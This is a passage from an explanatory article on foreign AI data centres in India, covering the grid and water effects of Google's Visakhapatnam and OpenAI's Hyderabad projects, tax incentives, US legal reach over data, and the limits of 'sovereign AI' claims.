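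Google replies that it pays for the grid upgrades its sites need. It has also promised to fund batteries with the local electricity distributor, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). Smith said Google chose air cooling because an assessment had found pressure on the local water supply. These promises are more specific than HyperVault's about green power and water. But air cooling usually needs more electricity, and Google doesn't disclose how much power each site uses, so outsiders can't easily check the effect on the grid.

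Activists in Andhra Pradesh want the state to stop approving data centres until it publishes independent assessments of their environmental and social effects. Gutta Rohith, of the local campaign group Human Rights Forum, asked why American companies could not build on their own coast. Smith replied that independent experts assess each site 12 to 24 months before a project begins. That doesn't fully meet the demand, because residents want to read the assessments. The request is reasonable, as it would be in Hyderabad, and would cost little compared with a $15 billion project.

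The public also bears some costs through taxes. The tax exemption to 2047 costs the treasury money if some of the companies would have come without it. NBM&CW's *India's Data Centre Capacity Grows Fourfold to 1,575 MW* reports the IT ministry's statement that India's central government does not subsidise setting up data centres, but this is true only in a narrow sense. States also offer support, and it is unclear what Telangana offered HyperVault to beat five rivals.

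### What "sovereign AI" means here

OpenAI called the Tata agreement a foundation for "India's sovereign AI infrastructure". Reliance also uses "sovereign" to describe Jamnagar, and the government uses it for the IndiaAI Mission (News Arena India's *India’s data centre capacity up four times as AI demand surges* (2026)), but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In OpenAI's case, the data centre will be in India and an Indian company will own the building, but the models will belong to OpenAI and the chips will almost certainly be American designs made abroad.

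Sensitive data at HyperVault would also remain within reach of US law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a US communications or cloud provider to hand over data that it controls, even if the data is on a server in another country. Leasing the data centre from TCS would not remove OpenAI's obligation, because OpenAI would still control the data. A provider can challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law, but it might lose. Encryption is only a partial defence, because a model has to process a document in readable form to answer questions about it.

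India would depend on American decisions about the models as well. OpenAI can raise its prices, retire a model or decide that a new one is too risky for a particular location. The US government can also intervene. Kan and colleagues note that in 2026 it temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra. They conclude that access to the most advanced models is "at the mercy of" Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. They also think both companies may eventually stop offering their most capable models to outside developers.

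A data centre in Hyderabad would not have protected Indian customers from those decisions. If the US government delays a new model, OpenAI can't install it on Indian GPUs, and customers have to keep using the old one. If the US government bans a model already in use, OpenAI would have to switch it off in India too. A bank that had built its fraud checks around that model would still have its data in India, but the checks would stop working.

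Kan and colleagues argue that a country can fully escape this dependence only by training its own model on its own GPUs, but most users do not need to go that far. A ministry could download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained system, and run it on Indian computers without needing day-to-day permission. However, Kan and colleagues point out that licences are becoming stricter and that the developer may not release the next version. The ministry's system would still work but gradually become outdated, which might be acceptable for translating forms but not for defending a network against attack.

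A country with its own model would still need foreign chips. Kan and colleagues write that South Korea can finance land, power and buildings but can't produce competitive AI chips simply by spending more, and that most countries are in the same position. Google's response in India is a factory at Visakhapatnam that will assemble complete racks from chips, cooling and networking equipment. This should bring some skilled work and faster repairs, but the chips will still come from abroad. Computing hardware accounts for roughly four-fifths of the estimated cost of OpenAI's first phase, and most of that money would leave India.

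### The risks that a local data centre does reduce

The location still has some value. Kan and colleagues themselves support building domestic capacity. They expect South Korean companies to sell much of their capacity to OpenAI or Anthropic, but argue that South Korea could then use it for its own models if necessary. Revanth Reddy argued more simply in September that computing power was becoming public infrastructure and that having it in Telangana "gives us an advantage".

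An Indian site would keep working if a break in undersea cables cut off foreign data centres, provided its login and routing systems did not depend on those centres. It would also reduce exposure to wars elsewhere, such as the one that has damaged data centres in the Gulf. Indian courts and regulators would have more power over a data centre in Hyderabad than over one abroad. Fewer foreign governments could demand the data, even if the US government still could.

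The building would also remain if OpenAI left, and HyperVault could rent it to another AI company or to an Indian developer such as Sarvam AI. How useful this is depends on who owns the chips. If OpenAI or an American cloud company owns them, it could take them away, and a new tenant would have to buy its own and wait for delivery. If TCS or another Indian company owned them, it could switch them to a different model much sooner. That would give India a usable fallback, though "sovereign" would still be too strong a word.
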